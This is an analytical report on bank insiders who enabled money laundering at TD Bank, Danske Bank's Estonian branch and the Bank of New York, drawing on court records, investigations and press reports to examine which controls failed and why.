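TD froze some of the 28 cards after it spotted possibly fraudulent withdrawals in Colombia, and Aquino allegedly had two of them unblocked. In his plea he admitted unblocking cards that TD had restricted for possible fraud.

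A check for stolen cards is not well suited to catching customers who are laundering money. A bank that blocks a card for fraud is usually worried that a thief has copied it, so it wants to know whether the customer made the withdrawals. In this scheme, the people controlling the account had made them. An honest banker who called the phone number on file might well have been told that the withdrawals were legitimate and lifted the block too. With a corrupt banker, the launderers could be certain the block would be lifted without having to answer questions.

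All three men were paid little relative to the money moved, though more than the tellers who served David. Ayala received about $1.10 for every $1,000 moved and Gerardo Aquino about $1.70, while David's gift cards came to about 12 cents. If Nunez-Flores charged his usual fee for all 63 accounts, he received between $1.20 and $5.80 per $1,000. The bribe totals for Ayala and Aquino are minimums, so their real rates may be higher. Higher pay makes sense because the work required an employee to invent a customer's visit and leave a record of having done so.

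### Rules that existed only on paper

TD's policy allowed no more than 15 debit cards on a business account, but its systems did not enforce the limit, and some of the five employees issued more than 50 cards on one account. The limit would be easy to automate, because the bank already has a count of the cards on each account and could block any request for a sixteenth.

Enforcing the limit might have achieved less than these numbers suggest. Nunez-Flores's 628 cards averaged about ten per account, so if nearly all of his accounts were business accounts, he could have stayed within the limit by spreading the cards evenly. Ayala's 150 cards would have needed ten accounts instead of six. Four more accounts would have cost $2,000 to $10,000 at Nunez-Flores's prices, which a network moving $4.7 million could easily afford. But the launderers would also have needed more shell companies and nominees,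 which would have slowed them down and left more for TD to find.

TD also required customers to be present when an employee opened their account or issued their card. This rule is harder for software to check, because the employee is usually the only source of information about who was in the branch. The Florida assistant manager opened more than 100 accounts for absent people after receiving their details by text message, along with payments through Zelle.

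The assistant manager opened at least one of these accounts while the branch was closed. TD could have caught this by comparing the time of the entry with the branch's opening hours, since no customer could have been present. That check would not have caught an employee who falsely recorded a customer as present during opening hours.

The remaining safeguard was the employees' honesty. According to the Department of Justice, TD prohibited staff from falsifying records and required employees such as Ayala to complete annual training on money laundering and bribery. The five employees' conduct was so blatant that better training would not have made much difference.

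### The signs TD missed

The launderers paid some of the bribes by Zelle into the employees' personal accounts at TD, sometimes directly from accounts that the same employee had opened. In those cases, TD had records of the payer, the recipient and who had opened the payer's account. It only needed to compare these records to find the connection, but it monitored very little of its Zelle traffic at the time.

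A payment from a newly opened account to the employee who opened it is much harder to explain than other payments from customers to bank staff, especially if it happens more than once. Those other payments can be innocent, because bank employees have friends and relatives who use the same bank.

Other signs were weaker on their own. One of the Florida retail bankers, probably Gerardo Aquino, opened dozens of accounts for foreign citizens at a single Miami address, but an accountant's office or a company that receives mail for clients might produce the same pattern. Nunez-Flores kept opening accounts in New Jersey for businesses with Florida addresses, which is odd but could be legitimate. The New Jersey employee in the charging document and the other Florida retail banker do not seem to have worried much about being caught. The New Jersey employee used several of the illicit cards to withdraw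 cash from the ATM in the employee's own branch, and the Florida banker arranged card pickups by TD email.

TD's own analysts had told it to look for such signs. In April 2019, a new team in its US anti-money-laundering department examined 74 accounts that launderers seemed to be using to send money to Colombia. The team identified the branches where the activity was most common and found that some accounts shared an address and an opening date. It recommended training staff at those branches, searching for similar accounts, reconsidering the rules on opening accounts, and investigating "inside jobs/involvements."

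The executive responsible for the bank's compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act received the analysis in July 2019, and the senior anti-money-laundering executives received a similar presentation in September. That month, several mid-level executives agreed that launderers were moving to TD because other banks had tightened their rules, and that TD would have to change its branch policies to stop this.

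Over the next 18 months TD adopted none of the recommendations. Compliance staff discussed new branch rules with the business side, but the bank dropped them because they might harm the "customer experience" and require more staff. From July 2020, compliance staff also tried to set up monitoring of business accounts with many debit cards, but TD never introduced it. Nunez-Flores began taking bribes in March 2021.

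Investigating insiders in 2019 might have caught someone, and it would have given TD a method for finding later ones. It would not have caught Nunez-Flores, Gerardo Aquino or Ayala, who had not yet started. But the team's list of branches included two where members of the five later worked, and Aquino's 86 accounts at one address closely resembled the pattern the analysts had described three years before he began.

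Legal analysts told Williams after the first arrest that charges against one employee would not by themselves support a major penalty against TD. That seems right in general, since any large bank will sometimes hire a criminal. But TD was in a much weaker position because it had been specifically warned about insiders and had rejected the remedies partly to save money.

### How the five came to light

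TD did not discover what the five were doing until law enforcement intervened in late October 2023. After Nunez-Flores's arrest, the bank helped investigators identify similar misconduct by the other four, so it evidently had enough information to find them once it looked. On October 30 it began removing the suspects and tightening its controls.

When prosecutors charged Ayala in December 2024, a TD spokesperson told Bloomberg that the bank had "identified the activity, reported it, and cooperated closely with authorities," according to Banking Dive. This could be true of Ayala if TD found him after the first arrest, but it would be misleading about the whole case, because the bank had missed some of the employees for years.

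The Florida branch supervisor worked at TD twice, and prosecutors linked the supervisor to the Colombian withdrawals in both periods. TD therefore rehired an employee whose earlier conduct it had either missed or failed to act on.

Edward Low, who stole customers' information at TD, had no connection with the Colombian scheme. He later worked at another financial institution, where in 2022 he took a bribe to falsify records and open an account for a shell company, according to the IRS. His accomplices used the account to commit at least $47,195 in fraud. A judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison in July 2026. References are of little help to a new employer if the previous bank does not know what the employee did.

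### How much of the money depended on insiders

In 2021, customers withdrew $151.8 million in Colombia from 12,227 TD accounts, more than five times the 2018 total of $28.6 million. Only about $39 million, over several years, is tied to accounts that the five employees opened. Even if launderers had withdrawn all of it in 2021, it would have been about a quarter of that year's total. The real share must have been smaller, because Nunez-Flores's accounts stayed in use until 2023 and neither Gerardo Aquino nor Ayala had yet started.

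Some of the $151.8 million was surely legitimate, since travelers and people with family in Colombia also use cash machines there. But tourism is a poor explanation for a fivefold increase over three years that included the worst of the pandemic. Other insiders may have gone uncaught, as the 2019 analysts clearly thought possible. Unless there were very many of them, most of the suspicious withdrawals probably did not depend on a bribe.

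The insiders look more important when measured per account. Nunez-Flores's 63 accounts handled an average of about $428,000 each, compared with about $12,400 for all TD accounts with Colombian withdrawals in 2021. The comparison exaggerates the difference because his figure covers a longer period and the wider group includes ordinary customers. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that accounts from a bribed banker, which came with plenty of cards and someone to deal with problems, were unusually useful to launderers.

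MLO-2 complicates this conclusion. Its roughly 30 accounts handled about $1.3 million each, three times Nunez-Flores's average, and it obtained some of its cards by showing screenshots of passports at branches that did not enforce the rules. Prosecutors do not say that staff at those branches took bribes. A network that found the right branch could evidently get much of what the five were selling without paying for it, though bribes made the supply more dependable.

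## Danske Bank Estonia: a branch outside its parent's systems

Bankers at the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, checked most customers and payments by hand. Launderers there therefore had much less software to evade than those at TD, who found gaps in a large automated system. Estonian prosecutors have since accused six former employees of running a money laundering business for the branch's foreign customers.

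Danske got these customers in 2007 when it bought Sampo Bank of Finland, which owned a small Estonian bank. The following year, it turned the Estonian bank into a branch. One of the Estonian bank's predecessors had built up a large Russian clientele in the 1990s and opened an office in Moscow.

The fullest account of what followed is the *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018), which the Danish law firm Bruun & Hjejle wrote for Danske's board. The firm also advised Danske on other matters, so it did not present its investigation as fully independent. Danske's compliance staff and outside accountants did part of the work.

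### What the €200 billion measures

A separate group of employees served the branch's foreign customers. The group had between 3,000 and 4,000 customers at any time and about 10,000 in total from 2007 to 2015, mostly companies and individuals from Russia, the United Kingdom, the British Virgin Islands and other places outside Estonia. They were 2 to 4% of the branch's customers in a given year but accounted for about 40% of its payments by value. Bruun & Hjejle also looked at about 5,000 customers elsewhere in the branch who had a foreign address, foreign contact details or a foreign owner.

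About €200 billion flowed through these accounts in nine years. The total covers money that arrived from outside and went on to recipients outside. It excludes transfers between the foreign customers, to avoid counting the same money twice. Adding the extra 5,000 customers barely changes the total, because they moved comparatively little. The 10,000 main customers held only about €1 billion in deposits at the end of 2014, so they mostly used the branch to pass money along.

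Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much money was laundered, though the €200 billion is often mistaken for one. By September 2018 the investigators had examined about 6,200 customers, starting with those who showed the most warning signs, and considered almost all of them suspicious. Those customers accounted for most of the €200 billion. But the investigators did not check each payment, and a suspicious customer can also make ordinary payments. They expected "a large part" of the payments to be suspicious but gave no percentage.

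The investigators also set a low bar for suspicion, counting a customer as suspicious if they had a suspicion they could not disprove. They did not conclude that any customer had laundered money, which would have required evidence of the original crime.

About 3,500 customers shared an address, phone number or similar detail with other customers in a way that looked suspicious, which was the most common reason for suspicion. Another 1,700 moved sums that did not fit the revenue in their public accounts. Software is good at making such comparisons. The investigators used a data platform from the American company Palantir, but the branch could have run simpler comparisons years earlier.

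### Monitoring by hand

Danske had planned to move its Baltic banks onto the group's computer system but dropped the plan in August 2008 because it would have cost too much and taken up too many staff. The branch therefore kept its own system, and the group's customer records and transaction monitoring did not cover it. Head office in Copenhagen could not easily look into the branch's accounts, and many of the documents were in Estonian or Russian.

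The branch compared outgoing payments with sanctions lists but generally had no automatic screening of any kind for incoming payments. It also did not check whether customers were politically exposed persons, meaning politicians, senior officials and others whose positions make corruption a particular risk. Compliance staff at head office knew about the gap in screening incoming payments by 2012 and mentioned it in reports to senior management.

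Relationship managers did most of the ongoing monitoring by hand. Head office auditors concluded in January 2014 that each had so many customers that effective monitoring was "in fact impossible." One of these bankers, Jevgeni Agnevštšikov, later told police he sometimes had 350 to 400 clients, when about 100 would have been normal, according to *Rinse, Profit, Repeat* (2020), an investigation by OCCRP, a network of journalists who cover organized crime.

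Danske Estonia is largely a case of missing automation. TD applied its scenarios to too few payments, whereas the Estonian branch relied on overworked bankers to notice anything unusual. A corrupt banker there rarely needed to lift a block, because software blocked so few payments. The same banker kept a customer's file and monitored that customer's payments, and the auditors listed this lack of separation among the branch's main faults.

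Joining the group's system would have helped, but perhaps less than expected. In June 2012 the Danish Financial Supervisory Authority gave Danske nine orders to fix its controls in Denmark, including its transaction monitoring. A monitoring system also compares payments with the customer's file, and at the Estonian branch the bankers wrote those files. Someone also has to act on the results. In November 2026 a Danish court partly convicted Nordea, another Nordic bank, which had shelved more than 200,000 cases instead of reporting them, according to ABC Color's *Condenan al banco Nordea a multa de 20,7 millones* (2026).

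People outside the branch had less information but still questioned many of its customers. Between 2007 and 2015, the branch filed SARs on 653 of the 10,000 main customers, while Estonia's financial intelligence unit, which receives such reports, sent the branch inquiries about 1,007 of those 10,000. In 2015 a correspondent bank, which handled the branch's dollar payments, reviewed ten customers from a list of 30 supplied by Danske and was comfortable with one of them.

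### The employees who came under suspicion

Bruun & Hjejle's team examined more than 100 current and former employees, as well as agents the branch had paid commissions to find customers. About 50 of the employees had worked directly with the foreign customers. The team searched the bank's data and public sources. The main reasons for suspicion were relationships with customers, unusual cash deposits, odd payments between colleagues, and payments involving suspicious counterparties.

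The team flagged 42 employees and agents and began reporting them to the financial intelligence unit. Danske also reported eight former employees to the Estonian police. The investigators used a higher standard for those eight, requiring evidence that made a crime probable.

Neither number is a count of insiders. The law firm wrote that it could not say with reasonable certainty how much collusion had taken place, and that some of the suspicious activity might have been unrelated to the branch. For example, a banker who deposits unexplained cash might be evading tax on a second job.

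The method could also miss bribed staff, because a bank can search its own accounts for payments from customers to employees but cannot see cash or an employee's accounts at other banks. TD's launderers made such a search easier by paying some bribes through Zelle. An Estonian banker with a shell company abroad would have been harder to find.

### Beta Consult Corp

OCCRP reported that 11 bankers in the unit for foreign customers had helped clients avoid money laundering checks by running shell companies for them. Its reporters had obtained leaked files from the criminal investigation, including emails between the bankers.

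Much of this work went through Beta Consult Corp, a Marshall Islands company with an account at the branch. Beta's owner on paper was a Ukrainian man who told the reporters he had never heard of it. Monthly reports on its revenue went to Juri Kidjajev, the head of the unit. One report, sent to his private email address, showed that Beta took in more than $150,000 in September 2012.

Beta's takings that September were equal to about 6% of the branch's average monthly gross income from non-resident customers, which totalled about DKK 1.5 billion (roughly €200 million) over nine years. One month may not be typical, but it suggests that the bankers had a side business worth protecting.

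According to the emails, a formation agent, a firm that sets up companies for sale, supplied the shell companies, and the bankers sold them to clients. In one email from 2009, Kidjajev counted 13 sales in three months. Each banker had a personal code number to add to Beta's invoices, so the unit could see who had made each sale. The agent's most expensive product, at €4,750, was a Danish limited partnership, which the price list described as "a comfortable jurisdiction to open a bank account at Danske Bank."

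Mihhail Murnikov, one of the bankers, told investigators that when a client wanted an account, a banker helped prepare the documents for the bank's checks. A committee then decided whether to accept the client. Its members included the branch's chief executive, its head of compliance and Kidjajev.

If this account is right, the head of the team that sold shell companies also helped decide whether the bank should accept the team's customers. The Estonian bankers allegedly used invoices and a logo for this business. Nunez-Flores did something similar at TD when he registered companies and then opened their accounts, but as far as prosecutors have said, he worked alone at his branch.

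The reporters also described personal benefits. The branch fired Erik Lidmets, who ran the unit before Kidjajev, in April 2010. An internal audit had found that his IP address had been used to log in to accounts connected to Zivojin Nikolic, an elderly Serbian man. Nikolic told the reporters that he knew nothing about the companies in his name and that someone might have stolen his identity.

The branch caught Lidmets, the head of the unit, with a simple log of who had signed in from where. Firing Lidmets did not end the use of Nikolic's name, and an account under the same nominee was still in use more than two years later. Goldcraft Universal, a company with Nikolic as its supposed owner, received about $2 million embezzled from a Georgian government fund between March 2011 and September 2012.

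While the Georgian money was arriving, Goldcraft paid $500,000 to Eridan, an Estonian company that Lidmets later partly owned. The payments were loans on paper, but the reporters found no evidence that Eridan repaid them. Police suspected the loans were covert payments to Lidmets for opening Goldcraft's account and hiding its real owner. He declined to comment because of the investigation.

Agnevštšikov deposited €143,850 in cash in 2015, shortly after he left Danske. He told police it was a loan from a Ukrainian man. The man's name matched that of the owner of three companies Agnevštšikov had looked after at the bank. Agnevštšikov had also paid cash for a €50,000 Range Rover, with money he said came from Russia. A former bank chief told the reporters that relationship managers typically took home about €2,000 a month.

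Wealth like this deserves an explanation, but it is weaker evidence than a record of a payment for a particular favor. The Goldcraft payments come closest, but the police only suspect that they were linked to opening the account.

### The trial of six former employees

Estonian prosecutors charged six people in spring 2023: Kidjajev, Lidmets, Agnevštšikov, Murnikov, Marko Teder and Natalja Komarova. Their trial opened in Harju County Court on November 13, and all six pleaded not guilty, according to The Baltic Times' *Former employees of Danske Bank's Estonian branch plead not guilty* (2023).

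Prosecutors allege that from 2007 to 2015 the six sold customers companies that hid the real owners, advised them on hiding the electronic trail of their transfers, and prepared paperwork for a fee. The six also allegedly let customers make transfers with no real business purpose, to obscure where the money came from. Prosecutors say the six hid this business from the bank's other units.

The charges cover about $1.61 billion and €6.1 million. According to OCCRP, officials had seized more than €2 million by 2020 from a bank account Murnikov had opened.

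The sum in the charges is less than 1% of the €200 billion, but insiders may have been involved in a larger share of the payments. Prosecutors said they had to show that the money came from crime before they could bring charges, and they included eight underlying crimes in Russia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Switzerland, the United States and Iran. Money from a crime that nobody has identified, or that a foreign government does not want to discuss, would be very hard to include.

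The Baltic Times and ERR News' *Photos* describe the charges as money laundering and do not mention bribery. This may be because customers allegedly paid the bankers for a range of services at listed prices, which a prosecutor can treat as professional money laundering without proving that a particular payment bought a particular breach of duty. OCCRP reported that police were separately looking into a suspected bribe to Kidjajev, but it concerned his later job at Citadele, a Latvian bank.

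No verdict appears to have become public by November 2026, three years after the trial opened, so the charges against the six remain allegations.

### Howard Wilkinson's warnings

Howard Wilkinson, who worked at the branch, warned head office on December 27, 2013. Bruun & Hjejle do not name him, but they describe his emails and the response in detail. The first email went to a member of the Executive Board, Danske's top management, and to staff in compliance, internal audit and the Baltic business. Its subject line was "Whistleblowing disclosure – knowingly dealing with criminals in Estonia Branch."

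Wilkinson wrote about a British partnership that had filed false accounts with Companies House, the UK company register. When he raised this at the branch, an employee helped the customer file new accounts, which were also false, and the branch kept the customer. He wrote that the branch decided to close the partnership's bank accounts only in September 2013, after suspicious payments and an apparent discovery that its owners included the Putin family and the FSB, Russia's security service. In January he reported three more customers, and by April he had also raised concerns about Danish limited partnerships.

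Head office took the first email seriously and sent auditors from outside the branch. They confirmed some of his claims and warned that someone might have tipped off a customer. In February a branch employee told three of the auditors that the bank had not identified the real owners of some companies because doing so could cause problems for the clients if the Russian authorities asked for information. In response to the findings, Danske's chief executive, Thomas Borgen, said his colleagues should consider stopping all new business at once and winding down existing business.

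The follow-up was much weaker. A working group stopped taking new offshore customers on February 11, with a few exceptions. The next day it decided to let owners the bank already knew open accounts for new companies, partly because of competition from other banks. It discussed taking action against staff but took none. Compliance staff also saw no reason to inform regulators, because "we do not yet have any suspicion of money laundering."

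Danske's legal department hired outside consultants to investigate alleged misconduct by senior staff, but two members of the Executive Board overruled it. The job went to the bank's own compliance department instead, with a list of allegations that left out the Danish partnerships and collusion by employees. By June 2014, the department had verified five of the allegations, was still checking two, and had verified the other seven only in part or not at all. It planned very little further work on those seven. That October, internal auditors told senior management that all of Wilkinson's allegations had been investigated.

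The branch meanwhile reviewed its foreign corporate customers and ended its relationships with 853 foreign customers, or 23% of the total. But relationship managers wrote the memos on their own customers, and a committee that included branch managers decided whom to keep. The review therefore relied again on the word of staff who might be colluding with those customers.

The branch closed nearly all the remaining accounts in the second half of 2015. By then the Estonian regulator had written a damning report, and the correspondent bank that handled most of the branch's dollar payments had refused to continue.

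### The 2022 guilty plea and Irene Ellert

Danske pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to pay $2 billion. It had deceived the American banks that handled the branch's dollar payments about its customers and controls. Its three years of probation ended on December 13, 2025, according to BB.LV's *Free with a Clear Conscience* (2025).

In its plea, the bank also admitted that branch employees had conspired with customers to hide the nature of their transactions, including by using shell companies. The 2018 report had described only suspicions of this. The admission is the bank's, and the six defendants in Estonia deny the charges against them.

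No Danske executive will face trial, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *No Danske executives to be prosecuted*. In November 2022, a Danish court cleared Borgen in a civil case that 155 institutional investors brought over their losses (Insurance Journal, 2022). The investors claimed he had failed to disclose information about the suspicious payments, so the ruling does not settle whether he managed the branch well.

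Danish courts have been much harder on people who set up companies for the customers. Irene Ellert ran a business in Copenhagen that created and managed limited partnerships for clients including Russian billionaires. The partnerships had no real commercial activity, and about DKK 29 billion passed through them and the Estonian branch between 2008 and 2016. A Copenhagen court sentenced her to nine years in prison in February 2024, and an appeal court upheld the sentence in 2026. It is the longest sentence for economic crime in Danish history, according to Dagens PS's *Kvinna tvättade 29 miljarder genom Danske Bank*. A Lithuanian defendant in the same case received six years.

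In another Danish case, a court in 2022 jailed a Lithuanian woman who admitted using the branch to launder DKK 29.5 billion, according to Euronews' *Lithuanian woman jailed for laundering €4 billion in Danish kroner* (2022). The two sums are so close that the cases may involve much of the same money, so adding them could count that money twice.

Ellert supplied shell companies and was not a bank employee, so her conviction proves nothing about the six. It does show how much the outcome of a case depends on the rules of evidence, because the Danish court convicted her without knowing which crimes had produced the money. Her case involved DKK 29 billion (about €3.9 billion), more than twice the amount in the Estonian charges.

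Her case also makes the handling of Wilkinson's emails look worse. In spring 2014 he had warned head office about Danish limited partnerships, but they were missing from the list that the compliance department received. The 2018 investigators found 53 of them among the branch's customers and considered all of them suspicious. The 53 partnerships shared seven addresses in Copenhagen, the same city as the bank's head office.

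### A deceived parent or a tolerant one

One explanation of the scandal is that a corrupt team deceived its parent. The alleged sales of shell companies ran through private email addresses, and head office could not see the branch's accounts on its own system. Branch managers repeatedly assured Copenhagen that their controls were good. In October 2013 one of them had a sentence removed from a memo about customers who used Russian bonds to move money for their own clients. The sentence warned that the arrangement could be used for money laundering. Even Danske's internal auditors gave the branch's controls the best of four ratings in November 2012.

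But head office had reasons to doubt these assurances from the start. In June 2007 the Russian central bank warned, through the Danish regulator, that the Estonian bank's clients were making doubtful transactions worth "billions of rubles monthly." Danske replied that a recent Estonian inspection had produced no "material observations." Bruun & Hjejle concluded that the opposite was closer to the truth. In 2012 two members of the Executive Board approved a memo that described the foreign customers as a risk to the bank's reputation. One of the two asked in the margin why such customers wanted an account there.

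The branch's profits gave Danske a reason not to press for an answer. Foreign customers produced 99% of the branch's profit before credit losses in 2013, though the whole branch contributed only 2.1% of the group's profit on the same measure. But in 2011, when other parts of the group were struggling with bad loans, the branch earned 10.7% of the group's profit before tax with about 0.5% of the group's assets.

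Although head office was too easily reassured, deception is a reasonable explanation for much of what happened before Wilkinson's first email. It explains the nearly two years that followed poorly, because by February 2014 the Executive Board had its own auditors' findings and the chief executive had raised the idea of winding the business down. In June he told the board of directors that speeding up an exit would be unwise because it might lower the sale price.

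The branch also did much of the dubious business openly. Its managers discussed the bond arrangement as a "highly profitable" product, and two members of the Executive Board received the memo about it in December 2013. Danske itself had decided to keep the branch on a separate computer system to save money, so nobody needed to bribe or deceive head office into doing so. If the court convicts all six former employees, that will explain how some customers hid behind shell companies, but not why Danske left the monitoring to the bankers who served those customers.

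## Bank of New York: an executive who gave launderers electronic access to payments

Lucy Edwards was a vice president in the Bank of New York's Eastern European Division. In February 2000 she and her husband, Peter Berlin, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that moved about $7 billion for Russian bankers through accounts Berlin had opened at the bank. Unlike the Estonian bankers, who allegedly looked after their customers for years, Edwards did most of her work in the first few months. After that, the customers sent the payments themselves, using software the bank had given them.

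The Bank of New York accepted a detailed statement of facts in its *Non-Prosecution Agreement*, signed in November 2005. The couple also described the scheme in court, and the blogger borislvin (2007) reproduced the transcript in *Стенограмма суда над Берлиным и Эдвардс*.

### The request that one manager refused

The software was called micro/CA$H-Register. A customer typed in the details of a wire transfer and sent them to the bank by modem. If the details were complete and in the right fields, the bank's computer sent the money without any employee taking part. Other large banks offered similar products.

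In late 1995, the people who controlled DKB, a Moscow bank, wanted this software. A company acting for them already had an account with the Bank of New York's International Retail Banking Department in midtown Manhattan, so it asked that department for the software. The manager was uncomfortable with the request and refused.

The DKB bankers knew Edwards through her work and asked for her help. She thought the best way to get the software was for her husband to open a new account at another branch. In early 1996 Berlin opened one at One Wall Street for his company, Benex, and applied for the software to the bank's Cash Management Division, which approved his application. Edwards installed the software in an office in Queens. In July the couple repeated the process for a second company, BECS.

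The first manager's refusal had very little effect. The company she had turned down used the same Queens office, but nobody at One Wall Street seems to have noticed. The bank also had no anti-money-laundering rules on who could have the software. Cash Management would give it to any customer with an apparent business need and the equipment to run it.

The launderers may therefore not have needed a corrupt executive to get the software. A stranger with a convincing story about imports might also have got it. But Edwards knew how the bank worked, and her husband probably looked like a safer customer than a company acting for a Moscow bank.

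### Commissions for "little work"

DKB sent money to the accounts in bulk almost every day, then sent instructions from Moscow on where it should go. Staff in the single-room Queens office entered hundreds of wires a day, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The Bank of New York Resolves Parallel Criminal Investigations Through Non-prosecution Agreement* (2005). Between February 1996 and July 1999, more than 150,000 wires went into or out of the accounts of the two companies, neither of which bought or sold any goods.

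The Russian bankers paid Edwards and Berlin a percentage of the money that passed through the accounts. The payments totaled about $1.8 million, or roughly 26 cents for every $1,000. Edwards told the court that these were "substantial commissions for doing little work other than setting up the accounts" and helping with problems.

After the couple moved to London in 1996, they paid Svetlana Kudryavtsev, an associate in Edwards's division in New York, $500 a month to be their contact for wires that went wrong. She also sent Berlin account statements so that he could calculate the commissions. Even if they had paid her for every month the accounts were in use, she would have received only about $21,000.

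David needed a willing teller at TD every time he brought in cash, whereas Benex needed Bank of New York to approve its software only once. After that, Edwards could live on another continent, and the volume could grow without much more work from the insiders.

One corrupt grant of access can therefore enable a very large number of automated payments. This is cheaper for the launderers than paying staff for each transaction, and fewer people have to know about the scheme. It also gives honest employees fewer chances to object. Some of TD's tellers did object, but nobody at the Bank of New York had to handle a Benex wire unless something went wrong with it.

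Payment by volume also gave Edwards a continuing reason to keep the accounts open, unlike the flat fee per account that launderers paid at TD. She and Berlin made more from the accounts than the bank, which earned only about $1 million in wire fees from them up to April 1999.

DKB later got its own account at the bank, where wires cost less than it was paying to use Berlin's companies. Edwards said she never heard a convincing explanation for why DKB paid the higher price. The obvious explanation is that DKB and its customers were paying for concealment.

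### The employees who asked questions

By May 1996, about three months after the wires began, Benex was already among the bank's top ten domestic customers for growth in wire revenue. The others included very prominent financial companies.

At a meeting in late 1996 or early 1997, the head of the Manhattan branches praised the One Wall Street manager in front of other managers for the fees from Berlin's accounts. The manager who had refused the software was there and was surprised that nobody seemed concerned about the wires, but she did not raise it with her superiors.

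Some employees questioned Berlin in 1996, and he gave them false and inconsistent answers. The bank's chairman, Thomas Renyi, told a congressional committee in September 1999 that these employees had relied too heavily on Berlin's marriage to Edwards, a well-regarded officer, according to testimony reproduced in *Дело БОНИ* (borislvin, 2007). Her reputation protected the accounts with little effort on her part. The bank later admitted that no employee ever spoke to her about her role in the companies, even though she was a signatory on the BECS account.

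Renyi had a reason to emphasize misplaced trust in one person, because the other explanation was that the bank had hardly any controls. He also testified that the accounts at first looked like those of a modest business. That is hard to reconcile with the May 1996 ranking, or with his own statement that the money flowed at a roughly even rate.

Edwards had little to do with what happened in 1998, when a sales representative and a manager in Cash Management each asked for a money laundering review of the accounts. A manager in the Funds Transfer Division told both that the bank had no automated system for this and that there were too many wires to review by hand. Edwards's help therefore largely explains how the accounts opened and survived the first questions, but the lack of monitoring better explains why they lasted more than three years.

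The bank's divisions also failed to share what they knew. Branch executives thought Berlin was an importer and exporter. They knew that businesses sending money for other people needed a license, and they would probably have closed the accounts if they had understood what he did. Cash Management staff understood his business, but some had never heard of the license and others thought checking for it was not their job.

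### What the bank could have known about Edwards

Bank policy required Edwards to get the chairman's written permission before becoming a signatory on a business account, and to declare her outside business interests every year. She never asked for permission and left the companies off her declarations. The bank could have found her without relying on her honesty by comparing its account signatories with its list of employees.

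In 1997, auditors found that Edwards had broken the bank's expense rules in London by buying thousands of dollars' worth of gifts for clients without proper approval and letting Berlin sign for business expenses on her company credit card. The head of the audit department recommended firing her, but the bank promoted her to vice president. Prosecutors and Edwards, however, said she had been a vice president since late 1995. If the bank's dates are right, she held a more junior position when she arranged access to the software.

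Edwards had special training in detecting money laundering, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suspects in Laundering Scandal Surrender*, so lack of training was not the problem either.

### Monitoring in the late 1990s

The bank agreed to buy an automated system for reviewing wires in 1997 and installed a test version that year. The system did not become operational until after the government's investigation had begun. In the meantime, the regular reports on Berlin's accounts showed the number of wires and the fees they earned, but not the amount of money. The branch manager did not know that billions of dollars were passing through them.

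Auditors nearly discovered the scheme in March 1998. They had a printout of all the branch's wires, including the large number from Benex and BECS, but they had been told to review only those that branch staff had entered by hand. The review therefore left out the wires sent electronically, which no employee had seen.

Even a brief look at the accounts would have raised serious questions. A "Sinex Bank" appeared as the sender of more than $3 billion, but it was not in any directory of the world's banks. It was a shell bank registered on the Pacific island of Nauru and controlled by the people behind DKB.

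The accounts were much easier to miss at the level of the whole bank. Renyi said they moved an average of $6 million a day, while the bank handled about $600 billion a day in dollar payments for other banks, which put Berlin's share at about one dollar in every 100,000.

Another bank, Republic New York, noticed suspicious activity first. It used a monitoring system it had introduced in 1998 to identify a suspicious account linked to the affair, according to American Banker's *Global Funds Transfer Attracts Probers*. It filed a SAR that August. The report helped investigators trace money to the Bank of New York, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported.

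Bankers said at the time that there were too many wires, moving too quickly, to monitor in real time. That was probably true, but Republic's report shows that a bank could already detect suspicious activity afterward. The Bank of New York filed no SAR on Berlin's accounts until the investigation was under way.

Launderers moved some of the $7 billion while the authorities were investigating. Renyi testified that the bank learned of the investigation in September 1998 and offered to close the accounts, but prosecutors asked it to keep them open. According to the 2005 agreement, the accounts stayed open at the government's request from April 1999. That month, another Russian bank began using Lowland, a third company of Berlin's with its own account and software.

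A current monitoring system would probably flag accounts like these within weeks if it covered the payments, which TD's system often did not. The software would also be worth less to a launderer now, because online payments are a standard feature of business accounts. An account that will pass the bank's checks is harder to get, and the bribed employees at TD were selling such accounts.

### What the 2005 agreement required

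Prosecutors agreed not to charge the bank if it complied with the agreement for three years. The bank paid $38 million, of which $14 million concerned the Russian accounts and the rest an unrelated loan fraud involving a Long Island branch.

The bank had to review the five largest client relationships at each branch, concentrating on money transfers. Every year it had to check whether each of those clients' three biggest counterparties were real, at least by searching the internet or public databases. This would have been a good test for Benex, since one of its main counterparties was a bank that existed only on paper.

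Employees had to send a written report of any possible crime to a central unit within 72 hours of finding evidence, and the unit had to track each report until the bank filed a SAR or decided not to. Under this rule, the two Cash Management employees could have reported their concerns to the unit as well as to a manager who had no means of reviewing the accounts. An independent examiner would report on the bank's compliance twice a year.

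The listed measures did not cover who could have payment software or how the bank should check its employees' outside interests. The bank may have dealt with these problems earlier, under a 2000 agreement with its regulators.

The bank accepted responsibility for its employees' conduct but did not admit to a crime in the Edwards case. The original press release was misleading on this point, and prosecutors amended it in August 2008, according to *U.S. prosecutors refute Russian claim in suit against Bank of New York* (Parloff, 2008). Lawyers for Russia's customs service had already been citing the release in a $22.5 billion lawsuit against the bank.

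### Guilty pleas and cooperation

Edwards and Berlin each pleaded guilty to two counts. One was a conspiracy whose aims included bribing bank employees, transmitting money without a license and laundering money. The other was helping foreign banks operate in the United States without approval. They faced up to ten years in prison and the forfeiture of two Swiss bank accounts, a brokerage account and property in London.

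The couple's deal with prosecutors could lead investigators to other people, according to American Banker's *Couple Plead Guilty In $7B Laundering Case At Bank Of N.Y.* Prosecutors asked the judge to keep the written plea agreements out of the court record, so it is hard to tell what the couple offered. The Department of Justice's 2005 press release described their guilty pleas but mentioned no sentences. A long delay would be consistent with cooperation, since judges often postpone sentencing until defendants have finished helping prosecutors.

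The couple identified Kudryavtsev as part of the scheme. Prosecutors had already charged her in 1999 with lying to the FBI about the payments, and she pleaded guilty in March 2000. Her plea deal called for several months of home confinement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Guilty Plea in Russian Money-Laundering Case* (2000).

### How much of the $7 billion was criminal

Prosecutors did not show that all of the $7 billion came from crime. Some of it may have been profits that companies earned legally but hid from the tax authorities. Edwards and Berlin admitted that they had sometimes helped people move money to evade Russian taxes and customs duties, and that they suspected many others were doing the same. After the scandal broke, a representative of the Russian bankers confirmed to Edwards that the purpose of the transfers was to evade these taxes and duties.

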